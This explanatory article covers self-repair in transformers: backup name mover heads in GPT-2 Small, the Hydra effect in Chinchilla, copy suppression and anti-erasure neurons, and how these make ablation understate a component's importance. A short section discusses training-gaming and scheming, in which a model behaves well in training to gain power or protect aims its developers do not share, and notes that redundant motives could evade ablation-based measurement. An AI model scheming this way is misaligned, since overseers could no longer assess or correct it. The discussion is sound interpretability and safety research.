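# Backup circuits, self-repair and the Hydra effect in trained transformers

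## What is a circuit, and how is a component's contribution measured?

Self-repair occurs in transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. When a researcher disables a component that helps produce an answer, other components change their contributions, and the answer suffers less than it would if they had stayed the same. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named one form of self-repair after the many-headed monster of Greek myth. They disabled one layer's attention heads, which carry information from earlier in a text to the current position, and a later attention layer became more important.

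Removing a component from a language model can understate its contribution, because the model may perform almost as well without it. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Pythia-410M, a small model with 410 million parameters. They chose ten attention heads that help the model pick the right name out of a sentence, and damaged them by storing their weights at very low precision. The heads' own contribution to the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by 1.70 logits, the units in which a model scores possible next words. The lead itself fell by only 0.54, so about two thirds of the damage never reached the output. The rounding was deliberately crude, so these figures are a poor guide to compression as engineers practise it. In a larger model, GPT-2 XL, they switched off so many of these heads that subtracting the heads' contributions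 from the lead would have put the wrong name ahead, but on average the right name still led.

### How a transformer scores the next word

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Researchers therefore either shift the logits so that they average zero or use a logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. The "lead" in the Pythia experiment is a logit difference.

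Most work on the internals of transformers uses a description from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of a running sum, called the residual stream, that the model keeps at that token's position. Each layer reads the sum, computes something from it and adds the result back in. What a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and neurons do this.

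The layers come in two kinds, which usually alternate. An attention layer consists of several parallel heads, each of which adds its own output to the stream. At each position, a head assigns weights to the earlier positions and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. Heads are the only components that move information between positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately and consists of many simple units called neurons. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer, and Llama-7B has 11,008.

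At the last position, after L pairs of layers, the residual stream is therefore just a long addition:

r = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

Here e is the token's starting vector, each a is the output of an attention layer (itself the sum of its heads) and each m is the output of an MLP layer. The model then normalises the sum, essentially by dividing it by its own size. To get the logit for each token in the vocabulary, it multiplies the normalised vector entry by entry with a stored vector for that token and adds up the products.

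If the divisor stays fixed, every step after the addition is linear, so the logit is a sum of contributions, one from each component. Suppose one head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word, an MLP layer adds 1.2, another head subtracts 0.3 and everything else adds 2.0. The logit is then 3.4. But the divisor depends on all the components, so removing one rescales the contributions of the rest. This rescaling accounts for some of the self-repair researchers observe.

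### Circuits

A circuit is a set of components that together cause a behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives the usual technical definition, in which the model is a graph and a circuit is a sparse subgraph that is causally responsible for the behaviour. The nodes are components, and the edges are the flow of information between them through the residual stream. Edges can skip layers because each component's output is added to the residual stream and stays there for every later component to read.

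The researcher chooses what counts as a node. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if the nodes are heads and whole MLP layers, and between about 229,000 and 350,000 if they are single neurons.

Researchers commonly test whether a proposed circuit is necessary, meaning that performance falls when it is removed, and sufficient, meaning that performance survives when everything else is removed. Removing any sizeable piece of a network does some harm, so a fair test of necessity needs a control. Li and Subramani compared removing each circuit with removing a random set of components of the same number and kind. For five of their six tasks, removing the circuit of heads and MLP layers did clearly more damage.

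The same circuits did much worse on a test of whether they were specific to their tasks. Removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy nearly as much as removing the task's own circuit. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points with one automated method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The circuits shared most of their parts, largely MLP layers. Much of a circuit at this level therefore serves many tasks at once, rather than being dedicated to one task with a separate backup.

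### Ways of disabling a component

All these tests rely on ablation, which means replacing a component's output while the model runs. The choice of replacement matters. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses the component's output on a different text. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) also describes optimal ablation, which uses a learned constant.

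Zero is an arbitrary replacement value. Later layers were trained alongside a component that nearly always writes something, so setting its output to zero can push them into states that no actual text would produce. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation more aggressive than mean ablation for this reason. In its experiments, a small model cut out of a larger one had to keep more components to perform well when the discarded parts were replaced with zeros instead of means. Mean ablation is less disruptive because it preserves the part of the component's output that is the same on every text.

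A resampled output has the advantage of being one that the component produces on another text. But it also carries information from that text, which makes any single replacement noisy. For each ablation, McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts and averaged the results, though the individual replacements varied a good deal.

Papers often call resample ablation "activation patching", and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats the two as the same. It lists six choices behind any ablation experiment, including the size of the components, the positions in the text where the replacement happens, and whether the researcher ablates the circuit or everything outside it. Earlier studies combined these choices in many different ways, so two papers that both report ablating a head may have done different things to it.

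Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the difference between methods on a scale. Their task is to judge whether a statement is true, and every statement has a partner that differs only in the fact asserted. A component that helps with the verdict will have one activation on the statement, a(x), and another on its partner, a(x′). With m for the midpoint of the two and Δ for a(x′) − a(x), any replacement value v corresponds to a dose

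λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

At λ = +1 the component's signal is intact, at 0 it is gone, and at −1 it has become the signal for the opposite verdict. Suppose a neuron has activation 4 on a true statement and 0 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives λ = −1, which reverses the signal, though the experimenter probably meant to delete it. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives λ = +1, which leaves the signal unchanged. Averaging over both kinds of statement therefore gives an estimate of the neuron's importance that combines the effect of reversing its signal with the effect of leaving it alone.

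### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

There are two ways to ask how much a component matters to a logit. The total effect is the change in the logit after an ablation when all later components are free to respond to it. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the logit with every other component held fixed at its value in the intact run. McGrath and colleagues write the pair in the notation of causal inference, where do(Z = z′) means forcing component Z to take the value z′, Y is the logit, and M stands for all the other components:

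total effect = Y(do(Z = z′)) − Y

direct effect of the change = Y(do(Z = z′, M = its intact value)) − Y

Because the logit is a sum, researchers can calculate a component's direct effect without ablating anything. They divide the component's output in the intact run by that run's divisor, then take the dot product of the result with the stored vector for the answer token.

A component can also work indirectly, by writing information that later components use, as early layers do. In the model that McGrath and colleagues examined, ablating an early attention layer had a large total effect, although the layer had almost no direct effect.

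McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect, which means that something downstream was offsetting the ablations. Otherwise, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation removes what the component wrote towards the answer and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures also correlated poorly outside the late layers.

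Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the discrepancy into a number for a single head:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If no later component responds to the ablation, the two are equal and self-repair is zero.

Their example is a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. They ablate it by substituting its output from an unrelated text, which usually adds almost nothing to that logit, so ΔDE is about −0.5. But the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has restored three fifths of the head's direct effect. Gupta and colleagues do the same subtraction for a group of heads. They calculate what the logit difference would be if the rest of the network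 didn't respond, then subtract that from the measured value to get the repair. For the ten damaged heads in Pythia-410M, this is 1.70 − 0.54 = 1.16 logits.

Self-repair can also be negative. If removing the same head lowers the logit by 0.8, self-repair is −0.8 − (−0.5) = −0.3. The extra 0.3 drop, beyond the head's own contribution, must come from later components that relied on the head and do worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as repair. For a head that was lowering the correct answer's logit, however, a negative value can indicate ordinary self-repair. If the head's direct effect was −0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, the formula gives 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 because the network has undone part of the change.

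Any such figure is a net amount. Repair in one place can cancel breakage in another, so a value near zero does not prove that nothing responded. Rushing and Nanda also measure direct effects using the normalisation divisor from the intact run, so a change in the final normalisation counts towards self-repair along with the responses of heads and MLP layers. The formula covers only what a head writes directly towards the answer. If a head passes information to other heads and a substitute takes over that role, the head's direct effect does not measure the contribution that was replaced.

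Self-repair means that ablation can understate a component's importance. Rushing and Nanda think this does limited harm to circuit searches, which have to sort components into important and unimportant ones. Since a few components matter far more than the rest, they argue, partial repair will seldom change how a component is classified. That seems right for clear cases, but the argument is weaker when a component is borderline, or when repair is complete or overshoots, which they say can happen on narrow sets of prompts.

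### From components to motives

A similar difficulty may arise when measuring a model's motives. A motive is an internal cause that makes a model favour actions for the sake of some outcome. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses a similar definition to predict what a model will do, without claiming that any single mechanism in the network corresponds to a motive. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that different motives can lead to the same behaviour. For example, a model may write working code because it favours working code, or because it expects a reward for it. Training-gaming is behaving well in training because the model expects this to be rewarded or to affect how it is changed. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, compares it to an engineer who wants good performance reviews rather than good widgets. Scheming is training-gaming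 in order to gain power or protect aims that the developers do not share. Carlsmith also considers it fairly plausible that a model will have a mixture of motives, which could make some of them redundant. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests measuring a motive's influence by ablating it and seeing how far the model's choices shift, but self-repair makes this procedure unreliable for heads. It might be unreliable for motives too, if one motive already produces most of the behaviour that training rewards and a second survives beside it, with no visible effect until the first is removed.

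## What happens when the heads doing a task are removed?

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the first known case of self-repair while checking that they had not overlooked part of a circuit. They wanted to explain how GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification.

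The test sentences were generated from 15 templates, a list of 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A logit difference of 3.56 means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

### The circuit for Mary and John

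A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any name that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this. They traced the circuit backwards from the logits, using a method they call path patching. For each head, they substituted its output on a sentence with three unrelated names and let the change reach the logits but no later head. A large drop in the logit difference meant that the head contributed directly to the answer. They then searched in the same way for the heads that supply those heads with information, and so on back towards the input. The direct paths in path patching can run through MLP layers, so the method measures something slightly broader than the direct effect defined above.

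The circuit first detects the repeated name. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. Other heads get the same result in two steps. Some copy information about each token onto the next token, so the word after the first "John" carries information about "John". Induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, then use this information at the second "John" to attend to that word.

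Four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) carry this result to the last position in the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, with S for "subject", because their output makes later heads attend less to John, the subject of the sentence. The output contains two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. To separate them, the researchers substituted the heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which one or both signals pointed the wrong way. The resulting logit difference was close to

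2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal)

where each signal is +1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when the name is a random one. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred John nearly as strongly as it had preferred Mary.

Three name mover heads, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head), perform the last step. They attend from the last position to the earlier names and copy the names they attend to into the prediction. Because the S-inhibition heads have steered them away from John, they place 59% of their attention on Mary on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring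 tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, work against the name movers. They also attend to names, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and guess that they make the model's predictions less confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

When the researchers replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. They left the MLP layers running, so the circuit accounts only for the heads' contribution.

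### Removing the name movers

Each class of head in the circuit has several members that do much the same thing, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had found all the name movers by ablating the three they knew of at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template with three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that the head outputs a name, but not which name.

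Removing these three heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, or about 0.18 logits, which suggests they were not the only heads able to write the answer.

The researchers then ran path patching again on the damaged model. Heads that had favoured Mary only slightly before the ablation were now the main contributors. Wang and colleagues set a threshold of 2%, which they describe as arbitrary, and kept the eight heads above it that did not already belong to another class. They named these the backup name movers. In the intact model the eight behave in four different ways:

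- Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 closely resemble the name movers, both in where they attend and in what they write.
- Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to Mary and to the first "John", and copy both names.
- Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mostly writes "John".
- Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". The paper's main text describes it as copying that name, whereas the appendix has it writing against the name.

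Only half of the heads in the group, then, simply take over the name movers' role. Head 11.2 favours the wrong name in the intact model, so it must behave differently once the name movers are removed.

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are doubtful members for another reason. Ablating 9.6 and 9.9 cannot change their outputs, because heads in the same layer run in parallel, and ablating 10.0 cannot either, because it is in a later layer. Only the effect of those outputs can change, through later MLP layers or the final normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues left both heads out of their experiment on this circuit because intervening on 9.6 and 9.9 cannot affect them. That leaves six heads that could have responded to the ablation.

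The negative name movers also changed. They lowered Mary's logit less than before, and 10.7 even began to raise her lead. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later attributed 39% of the repair by downstream heads to the two negative name movers. Together, the changes in the backups and the negative name movers limited the loss to 5%.

Performance falls much further when the backup heads are removed too. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues removed heads one after another from the isolated circuit. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.11, and also removing six of the backups lowered it to 0.81. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the original ablation with a different set-up and measured a loss of 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57, or about 11%. Removing the name movers and all eight backups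 together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

The discovery also exposed a weakness in testing only whether a circuit is sufficient. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit without backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the intact model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. That test alone would not have revealed the backup heads.

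They therefore added a requirement called completeness, which says that the circuit and the full model should still perform alike when the same heads are removed from both, whichever heads those are. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits and needs only one. A circuit description that lists just one will match the intact model perfectly. But if a researcher removes that sub-circuit from both, the described circuit has no heads left and should fail, while the model performs as before.

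The full circuit did well on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole class at a time, but badly when they searched for the sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ most. For the worst set, the difference was 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets found by this search mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say why they mattered. The eight backups are thus an incomplete list of what can compensate for removed heads, even for this one kind of sentence.

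Wang and colleagues suspected that the effect came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. They left open whether the effect occurred elsewhere.

### Removing whole layers of a larger model

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the effect while trying to automate ablation studies. An automated search needs a ranking of which components to ablate first, and the obvious ranking methods gave different results. Their model, from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, has 7 billion parameters and 32 pairs of attention and MLP layers, and was trained without dropout.

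McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test methods of editing the facts stored in a model. (McGrath and colleagues mistakenly credit the dataset to Wang and colleagues.) Each prompt gives a subject and a relation and stops before the answer, which is "baseball" for the Honus Wagner prompt.

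The experiment differs from the one on GPT-2 Small in two ways that affect the comparison. McGrath and colleagues ablated an entire attention or MLP layer at the last position of the prompt, instead of chosen heads. They also measured the logit of the model's top choice relative to the average logit over the vocabulary, because these prompts have no natural wrong answer, like John, to compare it with.

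They had expected a layer's direct effect and its total effect to tell much the same story, and the arithmetic of the residual stream shows why. If the final normalisation stays fixed and the replacement output adds nothing to the answer's logit, then

total effect of ablation = −(direct effect of the ablated layer) + (changes in the direct effects of later layers)

McGrath and colleagues call the last term the compensatory effect. They calculated it for every layer on every prompt, about 77,000 combinations in total. They had expected it to be zero or negative, but it was positive for most combinations.

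In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and its own contribution to the answer fell to about zero, as intended. Attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more than it had in the intact model, which is the Hydra effect, while the other attention layers hardly changed. In the intact model, several MLP layers had lowered the logit of the answer, partly cancelling what the attention layers wrote, an effect the researchers call erasure. After the ablation, these MLP layers lowered it less. The researchers considered evidence from individual examples largely anecdotal, so they then analyzed the whole set of prompts.

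"The Hydra Effect" compared the direct effect of each attention layer with the compensatory effect across all the prompts, and fitted a straight line for each layer. The slope of the line measures how much of the lost contribution the later layers make up. It was below one at every layer after the thirteenth, and at the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the loss. If such a layer had been adding 2 logits to the answer, later layers would typically restore about 1.4 after its removal, leaving a net loss of 0.6. The share of variance explained measures how well the lost contribution predicts the compensation from one prompt to the next, and it was highest at layer 23, at 92%.

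The paper in one place attributes the 92% to the Hydra effect, but at layer 23 nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less, and hardly any from attention layers contributing more. Attention had a larger share when the ablated layer was earlier in the network, though by layer 22 the MLP response was already a much better predictor. The paper's most regular case of compensation therefore involves very little growth in later heads.

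Compensation was hard to predict from direct effects in the early and last layers, because early layers have almost no direct effect to restore and the last layers have few layers after them that could respond. McGrath and colleagues also concede that the name "Hydra effect" fits the myth only loosely, since sometimes only one head compensates and the model usually ends up weaker.

### Erasure and repair in a toy model

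Growth in a later attention layer and reduced erasure in a later MLP layer both make an ablation look less harmful, but they are different things. McGrath and colleagues show the difference with a model of one equation:

y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, x is an early component that copies it (so x = u in the intact model), f is a later component, and y is the output. An experimenter ablates x by setting it to zero. For which f will y stay exactly the same?

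One answer is erasure, f = −x. The later component always subtracts whatever the early one wrote, so the output is zero before and after the ablation. The other answer is repair, where f = 0 when x = u and f = u otherwise. The later component does nothing while the early one is working and supplies the missing value when it isn't, so the output is u both times.

The table shows this for u = 3, along with two partial cases in which the later component cancels or replaces only 70% of the signal. Rushing and Nanda use the same partial erasure as an example.

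| Later component | f, intact | y, intact | f, x ablated | y, x ablated | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full erasure | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full repair | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 70% erasure | −2.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 70% repair | 0 | 3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | −0.9 |

The direct effect of x is 3 in every row. In the first two rows the total effect is zero, so by that measure x looks useless. The compensatory effect doesn't distinguish these two rows either, because f rises by 3 in both, from −3 to 0 under erasure and from 0 to 3 under repair. Only the actual values differ, because under erasure the signal never reaches the output, whereas under repair it does whether or not x works.

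In the partial versions of both repair and erasure, ablating x removes a contribution of 3 but lowers the output by only 0.9, so an experimenter would report that the network had restored 70% of the loss. Under repair, 2.1 of the original 3 survives the ablation. Under erasure, nothing survives, and the output falls so little only because the intact model was already cancelling most of x's contribution. Because McGrath and colleagues' 70% combines both kinds of response, it is a poor measure of how much of a layer's job gets done without it, though it is a good measure of how far an ablation understates the layer's direct effect.

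Erasure also requires less of the later component, which needs only x, while repair requires access to u by another route and some sign that x has failed. The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small have that access, since heads can still attend to both names at the earlier positions, and the S-inhibition heads, which come before the name movers, still mark which name to avoid. The sign of failure is built into the toy model as an assumption. The open questions listed by McGrath and colleagues include what the attention layers whose effects grew in Chinchilla were responding to.

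### Features and single heads

Both experiments measured repair by its effect on the answer's logit. But a layer may also write information that later layers use and that never appears directly in the answer. After layer 18 was ablated, the direct contributions of most later attention layers barely changed. Those layers may never have used what layer 18 wrote, or layer 20 may have replaced that information as well as layer 18's contribution to the logit. McGrath and colleagues could not tell which, and they suggest ablating several layers together to find out. If layer 20 was supplying the missing information, ablating both layers should disturb the layers that follow.

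The experiments also don't show whether single heads behave like layers. Wang and colleagues removed three heads as a group, on one type of sentence. McGrath and colleagues removed all the heads in a layer together and measured the response layer by layer. The growth in layer 20 might therefore come from one head or many, and the heads responsible might differ between prompts.

Rushing and Nanda later ablated heads one at a time on ordinary text, suspecting that removing a whole layer was too drastic. For many heads, the relation between direct and total effects was no cleaner than when whole layers were removed. Heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete, and for a single head it could range from almost nothing on one token to more than the head's entire contribution on another. They also found cases in ordinary text where the backup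 name movers copy names with nothing ablated, so these heads do not necessarily act as backups outside sentences like the one about Mary and John.

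## Which parts of the network compensate, and how?

Some components compensate for an ablated one by substituting for it, and others by no longer erasing its output. The two kinds look alike after the ablation, but their contributions to the answer's logit in the intact model distinguish them. Erasing components start with a negative contribution, while substitutes usually start near zero or slightly above it. Researchers have found erasing components among both attention heads and neurons, and substitutes among attention heads. They have also found that the final normalisation restores part of the logit even if no component responds.

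### Copy suppression

The two negative name movers in GPT-2 Small, heads 10.7 and 11.10, lower Mary's logit in the intact model and lower it less once the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues reported this change but could not explain it. McDougall and colleagues found the explanation by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of sentences about Mary and John.

In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing use a proverb to illustrate what head 10.7 does in GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, so the model predicts "war". Without the head, the model predicts "love" again. This mechanism, called copy suppression, happens only when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text.

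An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at every earlier position, and it attends more to positions whose keys better match the query. In head 10.7, the query should depend on what the earlier layers predict, and the keys on which tokens are in the text. McDougall and colleagues tested this using only the head's weights. They built a query from a single predicted token and compared it with the keys for the whole vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the token's own key. They then calculated how the head's output changes the logits when it attends to a given token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most.

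On real text, the researchers looked at the 5% of predictions where the head helps most, which account for half of its total benefit. In a sample of these, 80% were cases of copy suppression. They also removed everything the head does except copy suppression, so that it could use only the earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and could only lower their logits. This stripped-down head kept 76.9% of the full head's effect on the model's predictions, by a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. It kept 82% of the average effect on the model's loss, the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, but only 45% when they measured the size of the change on each token regardless of direction. Copy suppression therefore describes the head well on the predictions where it helps most, but less well on others.

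In the sentence about Mary and John, both conditions hold. The name movers predict Mary, and Mary is in the text, so the negative heads attend to that name and lower its logit. To check that this depends on the name movers, McDougall and colleagues replaced only the input that the negative heads receive from them, using the name movers' output on a sentence with three unrelated names. Without the prediction of Mary, the negative heads hardly distinguished the two names. On average, head 10.7's attention to Mary exceeded its attention to John by only 0.08, and head 11.10's by 0.0006.

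To measure how much of the repair this explains, the researchers compared each later head's contribution to Mary's lead before the ablation, x, with its contribution afterwards, y. The share of head c is

share of c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ(y_i − x_i)

where the sum runs over all the heads after the name movers. The 39% given earlier for the two negative heads is their combined share. Because the sum covers only heads, this is not a share of all self-repair, some of which comes from MLP layers and the final normalisation.

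This kind of repair is limited, because a head that only stops suppressing a name can restore at most the amount it was suppressing. Gupta and colleagues found that the copy-suppression heads in the intact GPT-2 XL lowered the correct name's lead by 0.41 logits. Ablating the ten heads that contributed most to the correct name removed 0.32 logits of this suppression. In Pythia-410M, suppression had fallen almost to zero by the tenth ablation. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small went from lowering Mary's lead to slightly raising it. This could still fit the limit, because the lead is Mary's logit minus John's, so the head could raise it by suppressing John.

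A copy-suppression head can also act as a substitute when the ablated component is another copy-suppression head. Head 10.7 normally weakens the prediction of a token before head 11.10 acts on it, so ablating 10.7 leaves a stronger prediction, which 11.10 suppresses more. McDougall and colleagues confirmed the link by letting 10.7 act on the output while blocking its effect on later components. Head 11.10 then suppressed tokens that 10.7 had already suppressed, and this explained up to half of the resulting rise in the model's loss. Whether a head replaces a function or stops opposing one can therefore depend on which component the experimenter removes.

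Head 10.7 has a regular function on ordinary text, and its role in self-repair follows from that function. Removing its direct effect turns GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. The same test on weights identified two of the three heads in GPT-2 Medium that most lower the correct name's logit, and the Pythia models contain weaker examples. In larger models, however, McDougall and colleagues found no copy-suppression head as clear as 10.7.

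### Backup heads

The same ablation has the opposite effect on the backup name movers' attention. When the name movers copy "Mary", the backups attend to that name less, while the negative heads attend to it more. Ablating the name movers therefore makes the backups attend more to "Mary", and because they raise the logits of the names they attend to, they copy it into the prediction.

This partly explains how backup heads can compensate for a failed head without detecting the failure. While the name movers work, their output in the residual stream turns the backups' attention away from "Mary". Without that output, the backups can attend to "Mary" and copy the name.

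McDougall and colleagues found evidence for this in the model's weights. For each pair of a name mover and a later head, they calculated how copying one name would change the later head's attention to each of 141 names, and ranked the copied name among them. A rank near 1 means the name mover's output draws the later head's attention towards the copied name, and a rank near 141 means it pushes attention away. The negative heads were drawn towards copied names, while the backups were pushed away from them. The calculation requires no ablation, so the result can't be an artefact of one. But it covers only the direct route between two heads, not any effects through components in between.

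The name movers only partly divert the backups' attention. Gong and colleagues measured head 10.6, one of the backups that most resemble the name movers, over 96 sentences. In the intact model, the head already gave Mary 29% of its attention from the last position, yet it added only 0.07 logits to her lead. After the researchers removed the name movers, it added 0.21. A randomly chosen head stayed near 0.01.

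It is harder to establish what the backups respond to. McDougall and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether they respond to the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit for "Mary", which is the direction of the stored vector for that name. The idea failed in both. It had been plausible because the name movers write along this direction, so the amount present would indicate how strongly the model already predicted "Mary".

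In one experiment, researchers split the output of the name movers and head 10.7 into the part along Mary's direction and the part at right angles to it. They then removed only the part along Mary's direction from the queries of later heads, keeping the normalisation fixed. This changed most backups' contributions very little, though it should have had much the same effect as ablating the name movers if that part was what held the backups back.

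In the other experiment, the researchers added larger and larger multiples of name mover 9.9's output to the queries of later heads. The negative heads attended to Mary more as the multiple grew, even when the researchers added only the part of the output along Mary's direction. The backup heads should have attended to Mary less, but adding only that part did not reliably have this effect, so the signal that suppresses them must lie largely in the rest of the name movers' output.

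Even head 10.7 reads more than the predicted token's direction. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 contribute to its preference for Mary over John, and slightly more of that contribution comes from the part of their output at right angles to Mary's direction than from the part along it. On ordinary text, recalculating the head's attention from the directions of predicted tokens alone recovered only 25% of its effect on the predictions. Including related words, such as plurals, and fitting a correction for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. No one yet knows what the missing signal represents.

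An experiment by Gupta and colleagues raises a further doubt about whether backup heads respond directly to the output of the name-copying heads. In the Pythia models, they removed that output only from what selected backup heads read, and left it in place for every other component. If the response were direct, the backups should have increased their contributions as they did after a full ablation, but their average change was close to zero or slightly negative. The copy-suppression heads did respond to the same intervention, so the method can detect direct responses.

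The backups in Pythia therefore seem to react to changes that reach them through other components, so the account of GPT-2 Small may not carry over to other models. This doesn't refute the direct route that McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, because the models and ablations differ. Gupta and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero at every position in the sentence, which gives the rest of the network more to react to.

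### Neurons that stop erasing

McGrath and colleagues had measured MLP layers only as wholes. Rushing and Nanda looked inside these layers for the source of repair and found a mechanism they call anti-erasure, in which ablating an early component stops a later one from erasing part of its contribution. In the toy model's 70% case, an early component P adds x to the right token's logit, and a later component N responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating P removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and self-repair is 0.7x.

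By definition, erasure requires P to cause N's response. If both instead respond to a third component earlier in the network, P still contributes x and N still contributes −0.7x in the intact model. But ablating P does not change N's contribution, so the logit falls by the full x and there is no self-repair. Contributions of opposite sign therefore do not establish erasure, and only an intervention on P can distinguish the two cases.

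To find neurons that behave like N, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Pythia-160M that comes just before the final MLP layer. They did this on text from the Pile, Pythia's training dataset, and kept the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer repaired the most. For each token, they picked out the neuron that repaired the most. On many of these tokens, the neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole was nearly always raising that logit, so measuring only the layer's total effect would not have revealed that some of its neurons were lowering it.

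A few neurons can provide a large part of the compensation. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head on the tokens where its direct effect was greatest. On more than 40% of these tokens, a single neuron in the final MLP layer restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. They found a similar concentration in GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models.

The same neurons often repair at several positions in one prompt, but different prompts involve different neurons. For the head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each token, and no neuron made the list on more than 16% of tokens. They suggest a link with suppression neurons, a type already known from GPT-2, which lower the probability of a group of related tokens. Such a neuron would have a prediction to erase only in texts where earlier components predict tokens from its group. The repairing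 neurons would then be similar to head 10.7, but each would act on a narrower range of tokens.

Anti-erasure by a few neurons also explains only part of the MLP layer's response. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the final layer's neurons hardly change after an ablation. The other 40% change a little, in both directions, and their changes largely cancel. The few top-ranked neurons can restore more than the layer does overall, because many others undo some of the repair. In Pythia-410M, the top 1,000 of 4,096 neurons accounted for only half of all the change. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron lowered the correct token's logit on average in the intact model, so anti-erasure doesn't explain the other large responses there.

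Later components may cancel earlier ones far more often than effects on the logits suggest. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream, counting an attention layer and the MLP layer after it as one layer. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer's vector tended to point partly against the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2 (−1 means opposite directions and 0 means no relation). Layers further apart did not oppose each other this way. Most of the reversal came from the MLP layers, while attention layers tended to reinforce one another.

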